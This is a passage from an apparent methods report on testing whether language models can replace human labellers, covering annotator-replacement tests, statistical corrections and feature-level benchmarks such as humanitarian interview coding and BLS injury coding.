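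$$t = \frac{-0.04 - 0.1}{0.448/\sqrt{100}} \approx -3.1$$

A value this low would occur only about once in a thousand tries if the labeller's true lead were 0.1, so the model passes against this labeller.

Testing against several labellers gives the model several chances to win by luck. The comparisons also overlap, because each labeller helps to judge the others. Calderon and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. With three labellers, any p-value below about 0.009 is significant after this correction, including the one above, which is about 0.001. The model's *winning rate* is the share of labellers it beats, and it passes the whole test if that rate is at least 0.5. With three labellers, it has to beat at least two.

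Calderon and colleagues compare models by their *average advantage probability*. This is the share of items on which a model does at least as well as the excluded labeller, averaged over labellers. In the example, the share for that one labeller is 92%.

### What the margin lets through

The result in this example depends on the margin. With $\varepsilon = 0$, $t$ would be about −0.9 and the model would fail the test, because 12 wins against 8 is weak evidence that it is better.

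Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 when the labellers are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts. They reason that expert labels cost more and are more reliable. A model can therefore fall further behind experts than behind crowd workers and still pass. If an expert did better on 18 of 100 items and the model on 8, $t$ would be about −2.0 with the expert margin, and a model with that result against each of three experts would pass. This margin may be reasonable for body-part codes, but it is a bad choice for threats. Calderon and colleagues list the harm from mistakes among the reasons for choosing a margin, and an organisation should give that reason more weight than it has in this rule of thumb.

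It should also set the margin in advance. In their data, nearly every model failed with margins below 0.05 and nearly every model passed with margins above 0.3, so anyone who sets the margin after seeing the results can choose whether a model passes.

Rare labels are a bigger problem, because a program can pass the test without ever applying them. Suppose five out of 100 posts contain threats, and three human labellers get every post right. A program that never marks a post as a threat ties with each labeller on 95 posts and loses on five. With a margin of 0.1, $t$ is about −2.3 against each labeller, which is enough to pass.

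In the experiments, human raters judged whether summaries were consistent with the original articles and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, gave similarly lopsided scores and passed the test easily, although its ratings over all four aspects of summary quality barely correlated with the human ones (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest reweighting the items to correct for this imbalance.

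The pass rates in these experiments are long out of date because they come from old models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The results are still useful because they show that a model can pass on some features of an item and fail on others, which a single test on the pooled labels would have hidden. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on colour features, such as the number of colours or a bluish glow, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. When the models judged emotional support for queer teenagers, all of them passed on sensitivity and none passed on four of the other nine aspects.

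Organisations with only one expert can use a variant of the test. They recruit less qualified labellers and check whether the model matches the expert better than these recruits do. A pass shows only that the model beats the recruits, which is easy if they label poorly, so it is not a good reason to stop having the expert label a feature.

### The AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to label many of the same items. Large projects often don't work that way, because each item goes to whoever is available. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduced a version in November 2026 that needs at least three human labels per item but ignores who gave them. The group includes all three authors of the earlier test. The new one works as follows:

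1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. Draw three human labels for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these all-human panels.
3. In each panel, replace one randomly chosen label with the model's label and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the all-human alpha from the mixed one and add a margin.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

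If the model is as good as a typical labeller, swapping in its label should leave alpha about the same or raise it. The margin for panels of three is

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

so it grows with human disagreement. If human alpha is 0.9, the model may lower it by 0.01. If human alpha is 0.4, the model may lower it by 0.06.

A change in alpha is hard to picture, but it can be converted into something simpler. Let $D_{hh}$ be how often two humans disagree, $D_{mh}$ how often the model and a human disagree, and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. If the model uses each label as often as the humans do, a formula in Omar and colleagues gives the change in alpha for panels of three as

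$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{D_{hh} - D_{mh}}{D_e}$$

Human alpha is $1 - D_{hh}/D_e$, so the margin equals $0.1 \times D_{hh}/D_e$. The model stays within it when

$$D_{mh} < 1.15 \times D_{hh}$$

The model may disagree with a human up to 15% more often than two humans disagree with each other. If two humans disagree on 20% of items, the limit is 23%, and the model's observed disagreement rate has to be somewhat lower to allow for sampling error.

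This test also handles rare labels better, because alpha corrects for chance. Adding the program that never marks a threat to the three perfect labellers lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.48. The humans never disagree, so the margin is zero and the program fails.

### What the AltRA-Test found

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Because some models cannot process every format, this gave 201 model-dataset pairs. With a standard prompt that told the model to reason before answering, models passed in 71 pairs. When each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, they passed in 95. A few of the 24 extra passes may be luck, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a weak model several chances to pass. An organisation that chooses its prompt this way should test the chosen prompt again on new items.

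Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews. With the standard prompt, none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments, the severity of hate speech, the quality of image captions or the intensity of loneliness. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with its best prompts.

Most of these datasets have no correct answers to check the test's results against. One exception is a set of photographs of everyday things, on which the average human was 94% accurate. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the humans passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test, though it comes from a task with clear answers and high human agreement.

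The recommended sample is about 100 items. In simulations, models that were better than the humans passed the test 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Yes-or-no features need larger samples, since the better models passed only 82% of the time even with 200 items. Many content moderation features are yes-or-no, so a platform that tests on 100 posts may wrongly reject a good model.

On the datasets where Omar and colleagues could run both tests, the verdicts matched in 68 of 94 cases. The two largest differences came from datasets where alpha between human labellers was only 0.20. On irony, nine of 11 models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. On the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed the AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. When humans barely agree, the verdict seems to depend a lot on which test the researcher uses.

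Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors the model shares with the human coders. For example, if the codebook classed injuries at a building's entrance as outdoors, but the model and every coder labelled them indoors, agreement would be perfect and all those labels would be wrong. To find such errors, someone has to check the labels against the codebook.

A pass also means little when human agreement is very low, because the margin is wide and the humans are close to random. In simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

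Pooling the labellers can also hide a minority's view. Four models passed the test for labelling the safety of chatbot conversations when the panels were drawn from all the labellers. When the researchers ran the test separately within 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx labellers. A platform whose rules are meant to protect particular groups should run the test within those groups, which requires at least three labels per item from each group.

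### Two questions to ask before automating a feature

Both tests compare the model with people, so they can't show whether the people's labels are good enough to use. Suppose a yes-or-no feature has two equally common labels, and two labellers are each right with probability $a$ and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Chance agreement is one half, so

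$$\kappa = (2a - 1)^2$$

This converts agreement into accuracy:

| Kappa between two labellers | Accuracy of each labeller |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.67 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 97% |

If human agreement is 0.2, a model that matches a typical labeller is wrong on more than a quarter of the items. The true error rate is higher if the labellers tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy.

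An organisation should therefore ask two questions about each feature. Do humans agree well enough for the purpose of the labels? If they do, does the model match them? The order matters because a model's success in matching people is no help if their labels are too poor to use. The answers give four outcomes, which the AltRA-Test datasets illustrate (human alpha in brackets):

| | The model matches the humans | The model does not match the humans |
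|---|---|---|
| **Humans agree enough** | Automate and audit. *Objects in photographs (0.88): the most accurate models passed.* | Keep the experts, or use the mixed tier if the model's confidence picks out its errors. *Intensity of loneliness (0.90): no model passed.* |
| **Humans do not agree enough** | Revise the definition before automating. *Quality of synthetic speech (0.05): all seven models passed with their best prompts.* | Revise the definition, then test again. *Persuasiveness (0.31): no model passed with the standard prompt.* |

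Looking only at the model or only at human agreement can mislead an organisation. On one feature of synthetic speech, all seven models passed a formal test of replacement, even though the human ratings agreed barely more than chance. On loneliness, humans agreed almost perfectly, but replacing a human's label with a model's cut agreement (alpha) from 0.90 to 0.69 at best.

Type of advertiser probably belongs in the bottom left of the table, because agreement among the dieticians was modest. Gitu and colleagues would automate this label, but that would reproduce the dieticians' disagreement on a larger scale.

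The level of agreement needed depends on the use. Omar and colleagues recommend 0.2 as the level at which the test result becomes meaningful, but this is far too low for publishing statistics. The customary cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 are more sensible starting points, though deriving a threshold from the accuracy the organisation needs is better still. For example, an accuracy of 97% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.88 under the assumptions above.

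A reasonable objection to this rule is that low agreement can come from careless or untrained labellers even when the definition is clear, and a model may then be better than all of them. If labellers are each right 72% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 11 is right about 95% of the time, so the majority label can be accurate even when individual labellers often disagree. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, swapping in the model's label raised alpha, as one would expect if the model was less erratic than the people. Before rewriting a definition, an organisation should have a few trained experts label a sample. If they agree, it can test the model against their labels. If they also disagree, the definition is the more likely cause, unless the feature is a matter of taste.

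### Wrong conclusions from good labels

A feature can do well on both questions and still lead to false findings, because the tests count matches on individual items while analysts usually compare groups. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions, intended or not, that result from the researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings.

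Researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as identifying hate speech or the topic of a tweet. Eighteen models labelled the texts with several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels, and checked whether the conclusion changed.

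The share of wrong conclusions was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. This measure gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and hypotheses where they did not. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference 26% of the time when the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. The smallest models were hardly better than random labels, which would have led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time.

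These numbers should be discounted somewhat. The study tested models of the GPT-4o generation, and current ones would presumably do better, although gains from size were already shrinking (a Llama model eight times as large cut the risk only from 37% to 32%). Some of the errors were also close calls, in which a p-value just below 0.05 moved just above it. But in roughly 60% of the wrong conclusions, the effect estimated from model labels differed significantly from the one estimated from human labels, and those errors are harder to dismiss.

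Baumann and colleagues found no significant link between human agreement on a task and the risk of wrong conclusions. This is weak evidence that agreement doesn't matter, because agreement varied little in their data. They had removed items on which the labellers disagreed, and only five of the tasks with a known alpha scored below 1. The finding does show that perfect human agreement doesn't guarantee correct conclusions, which fits the loneliness result. On the same five tasks, models that did better on the Alternative Annotator Test usually had a lower risk of wrong conclusions, but passing it didn't guarantee correct ones.

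An accurate model can distort comparisons between groups just as it distorts trends. Suppose 2% of posts on each of two forums contain threats, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% on both. Its specificity is 95% on the first forum and 94.5% on the second, where users use more violent slang. It therefore flags 6.7% of posts on the first and 7.2% on the second. With 50,000 posts from each, the gap is about three standard errors, and an analyst would report a difference that does not exist. Using the classifier to label more posts makes the false finding look more certain. Neither replacement test could detect a half-point difference in specificity on a few hundred items.

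Human labels are scarce, but their errors are less likely to correlate with the groups in this way. This explains why, in the study, 100 human labels led to fewer false positives than 100,000 model labels. With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was about 10%. It rose to between 30% and 40% when the researchers added model labels for the remaining texts without any correction.

A sample of 100 posts from the two forums would contain about two threats, too few to reveal a real difference between the forums. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, about 20% of conclusions overall were wrong, which was lower on average than for any method that used the models.

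Deliberate manipulation is also easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. An agency that wants others to trust its trends should therefore choose and publish its model and prompt before it looks at the results.

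### Combining human and model labels

Several methods use a small set of human labels to correct an analysis based on model labels. One is *prediction-powered inference*, the method behind the PPI++ estimator from the section on theory. Its simplest version estimates how common something is as

$$\hat\theta = \bar f_{\text{all}} + (\bar y - \bar f)_{\text{sample}}$$

Here $f$ is the model's label and $y$ is the expert's, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The bars mark averages. PPI++ multiplies the two model terms by a weight.

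*Design-based supervised learning* applies the same idea to regressions. In its basic form, it gives each item an adjusted value,

$$\tilde y_i = f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - f_i)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if an expert labelled the item and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the item went to an expert. If experts label one post in 100 and find a threat that the model missed, that post gets the value 100, because it stands for about 99 similar misses that nobody checked. Posts without an expert label keep the model's label. The analyst then runs the regression on the adjusted values. The method works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the organisation knows the probability with which it selected each item. Experts who simply pick the posts that look interesting break this condition.

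*Confidence-driven inference*, a related method, sends experts more of the items the model probably got wrong and accounts for this selection in the estimate. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, it reduced false positives to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced them considerably.

The corrected methods missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points, than analyses that pooled human and model labels without correction. Values like 100 make the data very noisy, and the number of expert labels limits how much of that noise averages out.

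The limit can be calculated for an estimate of the share of items that have a given label. Suppose the true share is half and the model errs on 10% of items, equally often in each direction. The variance of an expert's label is 0.25 and the variance of the model's error is 0.10, so with the correction, each expert label gives as much precision as 2.5 expert labels would without the model. A thousand expert labels then give the precision of about 2,500, however many items the model labels.

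Adding the model's labels helps much less when the label is rare. If 2% of posts contain threats and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the simple correction gives a noisier estimate than the expert labels alone. Even with the best possible weight on the model's labels, 1,000 expert labels give an estimate only about as precise as 1,300 expert labels would without the model.

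Baumann and colleagues found that, when 1,000 human labels were available, using them alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects. This is a little surprising, because in large samples a well-weighted correction should do at least as well as the human labels alone. Weak models and small samples are the likely reasons, and the comparison would be worth repeating with current models.

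Baumann and colleagues recommend pooling the labels without correction in studies where missing a real effect is worse than reporting a false one. A health agency looking for new hazards is in this position, since overlooking a dangerous product may do more harm than investigating a harmless one. But when pooled labels produce false positives about a third of the time, the agency should treat each result as a lead and have experts label a fresh random sample from both groups before it issues a warning.

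## Benchmark studies that measure accuracy one feature at a time

A benchmark runs classifiers on items that people have already labelled and counts the errors. If the researchers report the errors separately for each feature, or for each label within a feature, an organisation can use the results to plan its reviews before it has labelled anything itself. Marston and colleagues did this in June 2026 for the refugee interviews described earlier and based their review tiers on the results.

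### The humanitarian coding benchmark

Aid agencies ask people in camps open questions, and someone then has to sort the answers. In this benchmark, the question asked which of the household's needs the agency had not yet met. For each answer, the coders and the models chose one main need from nine labels: food, medical treatment, physical safety, income, education, water and sanitation, discrimination (which the codebook calls "inclusivity"), "other" and "unrelated response". The main need is therefore a single feature, and the themes in the results are its labels.

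The 150 answers are synthetic, because the researchers thought it wrong to reuse real interviews without fresh consent. They wrote a script for each answer that set the main need, any competing needs, the length and one of 16 styles of speaking, such as direct, rambling or implicit. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote each answer in the voice of a refugee. The researchers wanted difficult material, so they scripted more than half of the answers to be mostly irrelevant to the question.

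Two people experienced in coding humanitarian interviews labelled all 150 answers. They disagreed on eight, mostly over the labels "discrimination" and "other", and a lead researcher settled those cases. Alpha between the two coders was 0.938.

The 46 configurations came from 20 models, some run at several reasoning levels. Each configuration's final answer was the most frequent label from its seven runs. Measured against the reference labels, 32 configurations reached an alpha of 0.80, six fell between 0.67 and 0.80, and eight fell below 0.67. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest alpha, at 0.92, and Mistral Large 3 had the lowest, at 0.17.

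Model settings also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65 without reasoning and 0.84 with it. GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored 0.90 at its lowest reasoning level and 0.84 at its highest, although that gap could be due to chance. An organisation that tests one configuration and deploys a cheaper one can't assume that its tier assignments still apply.

Marston and colleagues conclude that the best models are about as reliable as experienced coders. Gemini's 0.92 and the coders' 0.94 are close but not directly comparable, because the first compares a model with the settled labels and the second compares two people with each other. If the lead researcher sided with one coder or the other in each of the eight disputes, the coders differed from the settled labels on an average of four answers each, or just under 3%, while Gemini differed on 7.4%. This comparison favours the coders,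 whose own labels went into the reference, but it suggests that Gemini is still less reliable than they are.

Most of the better models' errors were near misses. The coders had also rated how relevant every other theme was to each answer, so the researchers could distinguish near misses from labels unrelated to the answer. Gemini named an important but secondary need 6.6% of the time and a theme absent from the answer 0.9% of the time. Mistral Large 3 named an absent theme 45% of the time. Some of the weaker models labelled answers as education just because they mentioned children.

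The researchers then examined 14 of the 32 reliable configurations, one per model, and listed the themes on which each made a disproportionate share of its errors. They graded discrimination and "other" separately.

| Main need | Answers scripted | Models with difficulty (out of 14) | Proposed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 17 | 13 or 14 | Every answer |
| Income | 15 | 11 or 13 | Every answer |
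| Water and sanitation | 16 | 10 or 13 | Every answer |
| Education | 14 | 7 | None specified |
| Food | 15 | 6 | Spot checks |
| Medical treatment | 13 | 3 | Spot checks |
| Discrimination | 14 | 6 graded weak | Every answer |
| Other | 31 | 5 graded weak, none strong | None specified |

The study's text and its list of results by model sometimes give different numbers. Where they do, the table shows the number from the text first and the number from the list second. The order of the themes is nearly the same with either set of numbers.

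No model was graded "strong" at recognising needs outside the list, such as electricity or clothing, but this makes the models look weaker than they were, because the threshold for "strong" varied by feature. A model had to be right on more than 91% of these "other" answers, but on only 75% of the answers that used slang or metaphor. Nine of the 14 models were right on 80% to 91% of the "other" answers, which would have counted as strong on slang.

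### Whether the proposed tiers would work

The proposed level of review depends on the label the model assigns. The proposal leaves out education, although half of the models had difficulty with it.

There is little evidence for deciding which themes can run unsupervised and which need expert review, because each of the main themes has only 13 to 17 scripted answers. If a model got 14 of 17 safety answers and 12 of 13 medical answers right, its accuracy would be 82% on safety and 92% on medical treatment, but the 95% confidence intervals would be 57% to 96% and 64% to almost 100%. Telling the two accuracies apart would require an audit sample many times larger.

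Nearly all of the models did poorly on safety, but they all labelled the same answers, so three or four confusing answers could have made safety look hard for every model.

The tiers also suit some models better than others. Six of the 14 models had difficulty with food and another three with medical treatment, so nine were weak on one of the two lightly checked themes. Spot checks might be enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had difficulty with neither, but they look riskier for Claude Opus 4.6, which had difficulty with food.

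A more basic problem is that a wrong label can send an interview to the wrong level of review. Reviewers who check only the answers labelled "safety" can find false alarms, but not the safety needs that the model missed.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 interviews are mainly about safety. The model labels 80 of them correctly, 12 as food or medical treatment, and eight as income, water or discrimination. Reviewers read every interview with one of those last three labels, so they correct all eight. If spot checks cover 10% of the food and medical labels, they catch about one of the 12. About 11 of the 100 safety interviews therefore keep the wrong label, while most of the time reviewers spend on safety goes to confirming the 80 labels that were already correct.

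A better rule might be to have the model also flag every interview that contains any sign of danger or discrimination, and to have a person read all the flagged interviews. The better models mostly went wrong in ranking several real needs, and flagging doesn't require any ranking. Marston and colleagues similarly recommend showing analysts the secondary themes of each answer. In live use those themes would have to come from the model, since the human ratings exist only for the benchmark. An agency would also need to audit a random sample of the unflagged interviews.

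Review on this scale would use up much of the time that automation saves. Marston and colleagues report a 94% saving, from 450 minutes of coding to 25 minutes of operating the software. They leave out checking time on the grounds that human coding needs checking too. The four themes with full review account for 62 of the 150 scripted answers. Rereading those answers at the coders' pace of three minutes each would take about three hours and cut the saving to roughly 50%. The researchers also disclose that Kobo, the organisation behind the study, builds software of this kind. I would therefore give the 94% figure little weight when planning staff time.

 

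The answers were also all synthetic and in English, whereas real interviews include dialects and translation errors. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* (Deiner, Deiner and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on both synthetic and real social media posts, comparing its judgements of the cause of conjunctivitis (pink eye) outbreaks with those of two ophthalmologists. Averaged over the possible causes, GPT-4 found 63% of the cases that the ophthalmologists identified in synthetic posts, 47% in forum posts and 10% in Twitter posts. There were only 26 to 38 posts of each kind, and the synthetic ones came from simple templates. Even so, a good score on synthetic text is weak evidence that a model can handle real text.

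### Explicit and implied features

Marston and colleagues attribute the differences between themes to how people talk about them. People say openly that they are hungry, but they may only hint at violence because speaking about it is dangerous. This is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it well because the researchers assigned speaking styles at random, so the scripts expressed safety needs no more indirectly than food needs. The explanation also fits water and sanitation poorly, since a broken latrine is a concrete need.

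The same study has better evidence that implied information is hard for models. In 36 answers, the main need was implied or buried under other content. GPT-5.4 was right on 91% of all answers but on no more than 75% of these 36. Only four of the 14 models did better than 75% on them.

Even a plain fact is hard to label from nursing notes that leave it out. In *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care*, Pilz, Gebert and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the notes of 11 residents in two German nursing homes. The model proposed values for 12 features, and nurses accepted or rejected each proposal. The nurses fully agreed with 84% of the proposals on mobility and daily life, such as whether a resident stayed in their own room, and with 69% of those on medical history, such as dementia, epilepsy or past falls.

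The model did worse on medical history, even though a diagnosis of epilepsy is more clear-cut than a preference for quiet routines, mainly because the notes were ambiguous or didn't mention the condition. An expert reading the same notes would have the same problem, so the nursing home would gain more from connecting the model to the medical records than from adding a reviewer.

Both percentages are probably too high, because the nurses saw the model's proposal before judging it and nobody labelled the notes independently. The 219 ratings also overstate the sample size, because two nurses rated each resident's proposals. With 11 residents and 12 features, the model had at most 132 separate facts to get right.

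Social media posts have similar gaps, since people who write about a pink eye outbreak seldom say whether a virus or a bacterium caused it. GPT-4 identified only 38% of the outbreaks that the ophthalmologists judged to be viral, though it rarely called an outbreak viral when they did not (its specificity was 96%).

### Concrete and interpretive features

Some features require judgement even when all the relevant words are in the text. *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (Cardozo, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The model and two certified counsellors labelled the techniques in 72 messages from two Spanish-language practice sessions in which a chatbot played the teenager. Kappa between the model and the counsellors was 0.91 for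 giving information, between 0.66 and 0.77 for open questions and affirmations, and 0.00 for complex reflections, in which the counsellor puts an unspoken feeling into words.

That zero may be weak evidence of the model's judgement. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one labeller never uses a label that the other uses. This can easily happen with an uncommon technique in a sample of 72 messages. The result gives no reason to automate complex reflections, but it doesn't establish that the model can't recognise them.

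In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, a review of 42 health studies, Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues (2026) similarly report that models and people often agreed on more than 80% of descriptive themes but on only about 30% of culturally nuanced ones. However, this contrast matches the results of a single study of ChatGPT-4 that the review cites, by Sakaguchi and colleagues. Another study in the review found that Llama 3 70B was accurate on yes-or-no and concrete codes but produced many false positives on codes for behaviour and relationships.

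Results are more mixed for news coverage of suicide. The World Health Organization has guidelines for journalists because careless reports can lead to imitation. In *Applying language models for suicide prevention* (Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4, Claude Opus and two psychology students checked 40 Hebrew newspaper articles against 13 of the criteria. The four raters gave similar scores on prevention (whether the article mentions warning signs or sources of help) but differed on complexity (whether it blames a single cause) and sensationalism.

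So far this fits the idea that concrete features are easier, but the raters also differed on prominence, which includes whether the headline mentions suicide. Judging that takes almost no interpretation. Claude's scores were lower than everyone else's. The test also compared only the raters' typical scores, so two raters could pass it while disagreeing about many individual articles. *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage* (Levi-Belz and Elyoseph, 2026), a follow-up with 120 articles in three languages, reports agreement of 0.77 between its system and expert raters. A newsroom would need a separate figure for each criterion before it could decide which ones to automate.

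Features that are a matter of degree, such as how negative or severe something is, add another difficulty because a model can understand the text and still draw the line in a different place than human labellers do. In *LLM-based annotation and token-augmented modeling for emotional tone classification*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label 10,392 posts from cancer support forums that already had human labels. The human labels put 11% of the posts in the "very negative" class and the model put 46% there, so a charity that switched from human labels to this model would see about four times as many posts in that class.

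Xu and colleagues merged "very negative" with "negative" and concluded that most of the disagreement lay between those two classes, but the totals suggest that most of it lay elsewhere. With four classes, the model must have labelled at least 35% of posts differently from the humans. With three, it still labelled at least 25% differently, mostly by moving neutral posts into the negative class. Merging labels is a sensible way to repair a taxonomy, but here it removed less than a third of the minimum disagreement.

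The model also extracted two more concrete features from each post: the type of cancer and whether the writer was a patient or a caregiver. These look like good candidates for automation, but Xu and colleagues did not formally check them against human labels. Adding them to the text helped other classifiers predict emotional tone, but the tone labels came from GPT-4o-mini itself, so the improvement doesn't show that either feature was extracted accurately.

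### Rare labels and missing properties

In the conjunctivitis posts, low agreement on one rare label may have had more to do with implied information than with rarity, although rare labels are widely expected to be harder. Kappa across all the raters was 0.78 for allergic outbreaks but only 0.37 for acute haemorrhagic conjunctivitis, a rare and severe form that makes the eyes bleed. The synthetic posts about this form mostly described symptoms and avoided its name. The raters agreed perfectly on whether a post mentioned croup or a broken leg, and almost perfectly on head lice, which were also side topics but which people name outright.

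The humanitarian benchmark's main themes were about equally common by design, so rarity can't explain why safety was harder than food. These studies therefore give little evidence that rare labels are harder to recognise, although errors on them are harder to measure.

Models can also mislabel items to which no label applies. In the Belgian advertising study, Gitu and colleagues found that all four models chose "none" too rarely. Compared with the consensus of the crowd workers, the worst model used it 12 percentage points less often for special offers and 14 points less often for marketing strategies. Two models overstated the use of events by 17 points, and three understated the use of cartoon and other characters by 6 to 11 points. A regulator relying on these labels would overestimate how heavily companies promote their food but underestimate their use of characters, probably the technique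 it cares about most.

The way the researchers asked the questions may explain part of this. The models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each label, so an advertisement with no strategies is labelled correctly only if every answer is right. A model with a 2% false alarm rate on each of ten questions would look accurate when each question is scored alone, but if the errors are independent, it would find at least one strategy in about 18% of advertisements that have none.

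Models in other studies also tended to find a property where there was none. The humanitarian models often chose the nearest listed need when "other" was correct, and GPT-4o-mini's labels reduced the share of neutral cancer posts from 42% to 24%. This tendency isn't universal, since GPT-4 missed most of the viral outbreaks. But a benchmark with few items that lack the property will hide such false alarms, so an organisation should include many of these items in its own test.

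### Features on which people disagree

The properties that make a feature hard for models often make it hard for people too. The table compares model and human agreement for features where the studies measured both. The measures differ between rows, so comparisons are useful only within a row. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on numerical ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

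| Feature | Items | Model | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol in an advertisement | 400 advertisements | Four models | Above 0.95 (AC1) | Above 0.95 |
| Main unmet need | 150 answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 (alpha) | 0.92 |
| Following suicide-reporting guidelines | 40 articles | GPT-4 | 0.92 (ICC) | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| Following suicide-reporting guidelines | 40 articles | Claude Opus | 0.92 (ICC) | 0.73 to 0.78 |
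| Steps completed in a counselling session | 42 ratings | GPT-4.1 | 0.53 (kappa) | 0.67 with one coder |
| Severity of an outbreak | 90 posts | GPT-4 | 0.38 (ICC) | 0.69 |

In the last two rows, the model appears to agree with people better than they agree with each other, but the counselling result is less impressive than it looks because the model agreed much more with one counsellor than with the other. Cardozo and colleagues also report an overall kappa of 0.49 for the model and both counsellors together. This is roughly the average of the three pairs, so the model's kappa with the second counsellor must have been only about 0.3.

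For severity, the agreement between the two ophthalmologists is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.61. The definition may also be a problem. The instructions reserved "severe" for life-threatening cases, and pink eye is almost never life-threatening, but GPT-4 gave that label to a post about bleeding eyes and failing vision. Raters who followed the wording would give different answers from those who used their clinical judgment. Rewriting the scale around loss of sight could fix this, but until that happens, GPT-4's score of 0.69 is a poor reason to automate severity labelling.

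Expertise also doesn't guarantee agreement. Kappa for whether an outbreak was infectious was 0.25 between the ophthalmologists and 0.58 between two people with no medical training. The gap could partly be chance, since the sample was 90 posts, but sending this feature to a specialist might not settle the correct label.

In the humanitarian benchmark, the coders' few disagreements were mostly about discrimination and "other", so those categories need clearer definitions before anyone can say how well a model applies them. Physical safety was hard for the models but apparently not for the coders, so it is the stronger case for expert review.

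Comparing features across studies is a weak way to learn which properties matter, because the models, prompts and reference labels also differ. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies in which agreement between models and people ranged from 36% to 99%. Fifty-six of the studies reported no model settings, so readers can't tell how much of that range comes from the features.

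Scripted answers like those in the humanitarian benchmark would allow a cleaner test of whether safety is hard to label in itself or only when people hint at it. Researchers could write the same need in a direct and an implicit style, keep everything else fixed and compare the error rates. The existing set is too small for this, with nine direct and 17 implicit answers spread over all the themes, but a few hundred new scripts would be enough.

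## Injury and cancer statistics: two systems that automate label by label

An agency that relies on a classifier for years has to deal with new hazards, revised taxonomies and a shrinking supply of human labels, problems that do not arise when a benchmark tests it on a fixed set of items. Two large US programmes have published enough about their systems to show how they handle these changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began coding workplace injuries by machine with its 2014 survey, and cancer registries began coding pathology reports by machine in 2021.

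### Six codes, automated one at a time

BLS collects more than 200,000 injury descriptions a year through its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII). Before the 2014 survey, people coded all of them. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) explains that this took a lot of staff time and that coders in different regions coded inconsistently. BLS first used its models only to review codes and later used them to assign codes.

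The early system had a separate model for each of the five main codes, so BLS could decide about each one on its own. BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, dated April 2025, gives the machine's share of each code up to the 2023 survey. These are the percentages for selected years:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Part of body | Source | Secondary source | Event |
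|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 25 | 0 | 14 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 71 | 91 | 73 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 50 | 73 | 66 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 81 |

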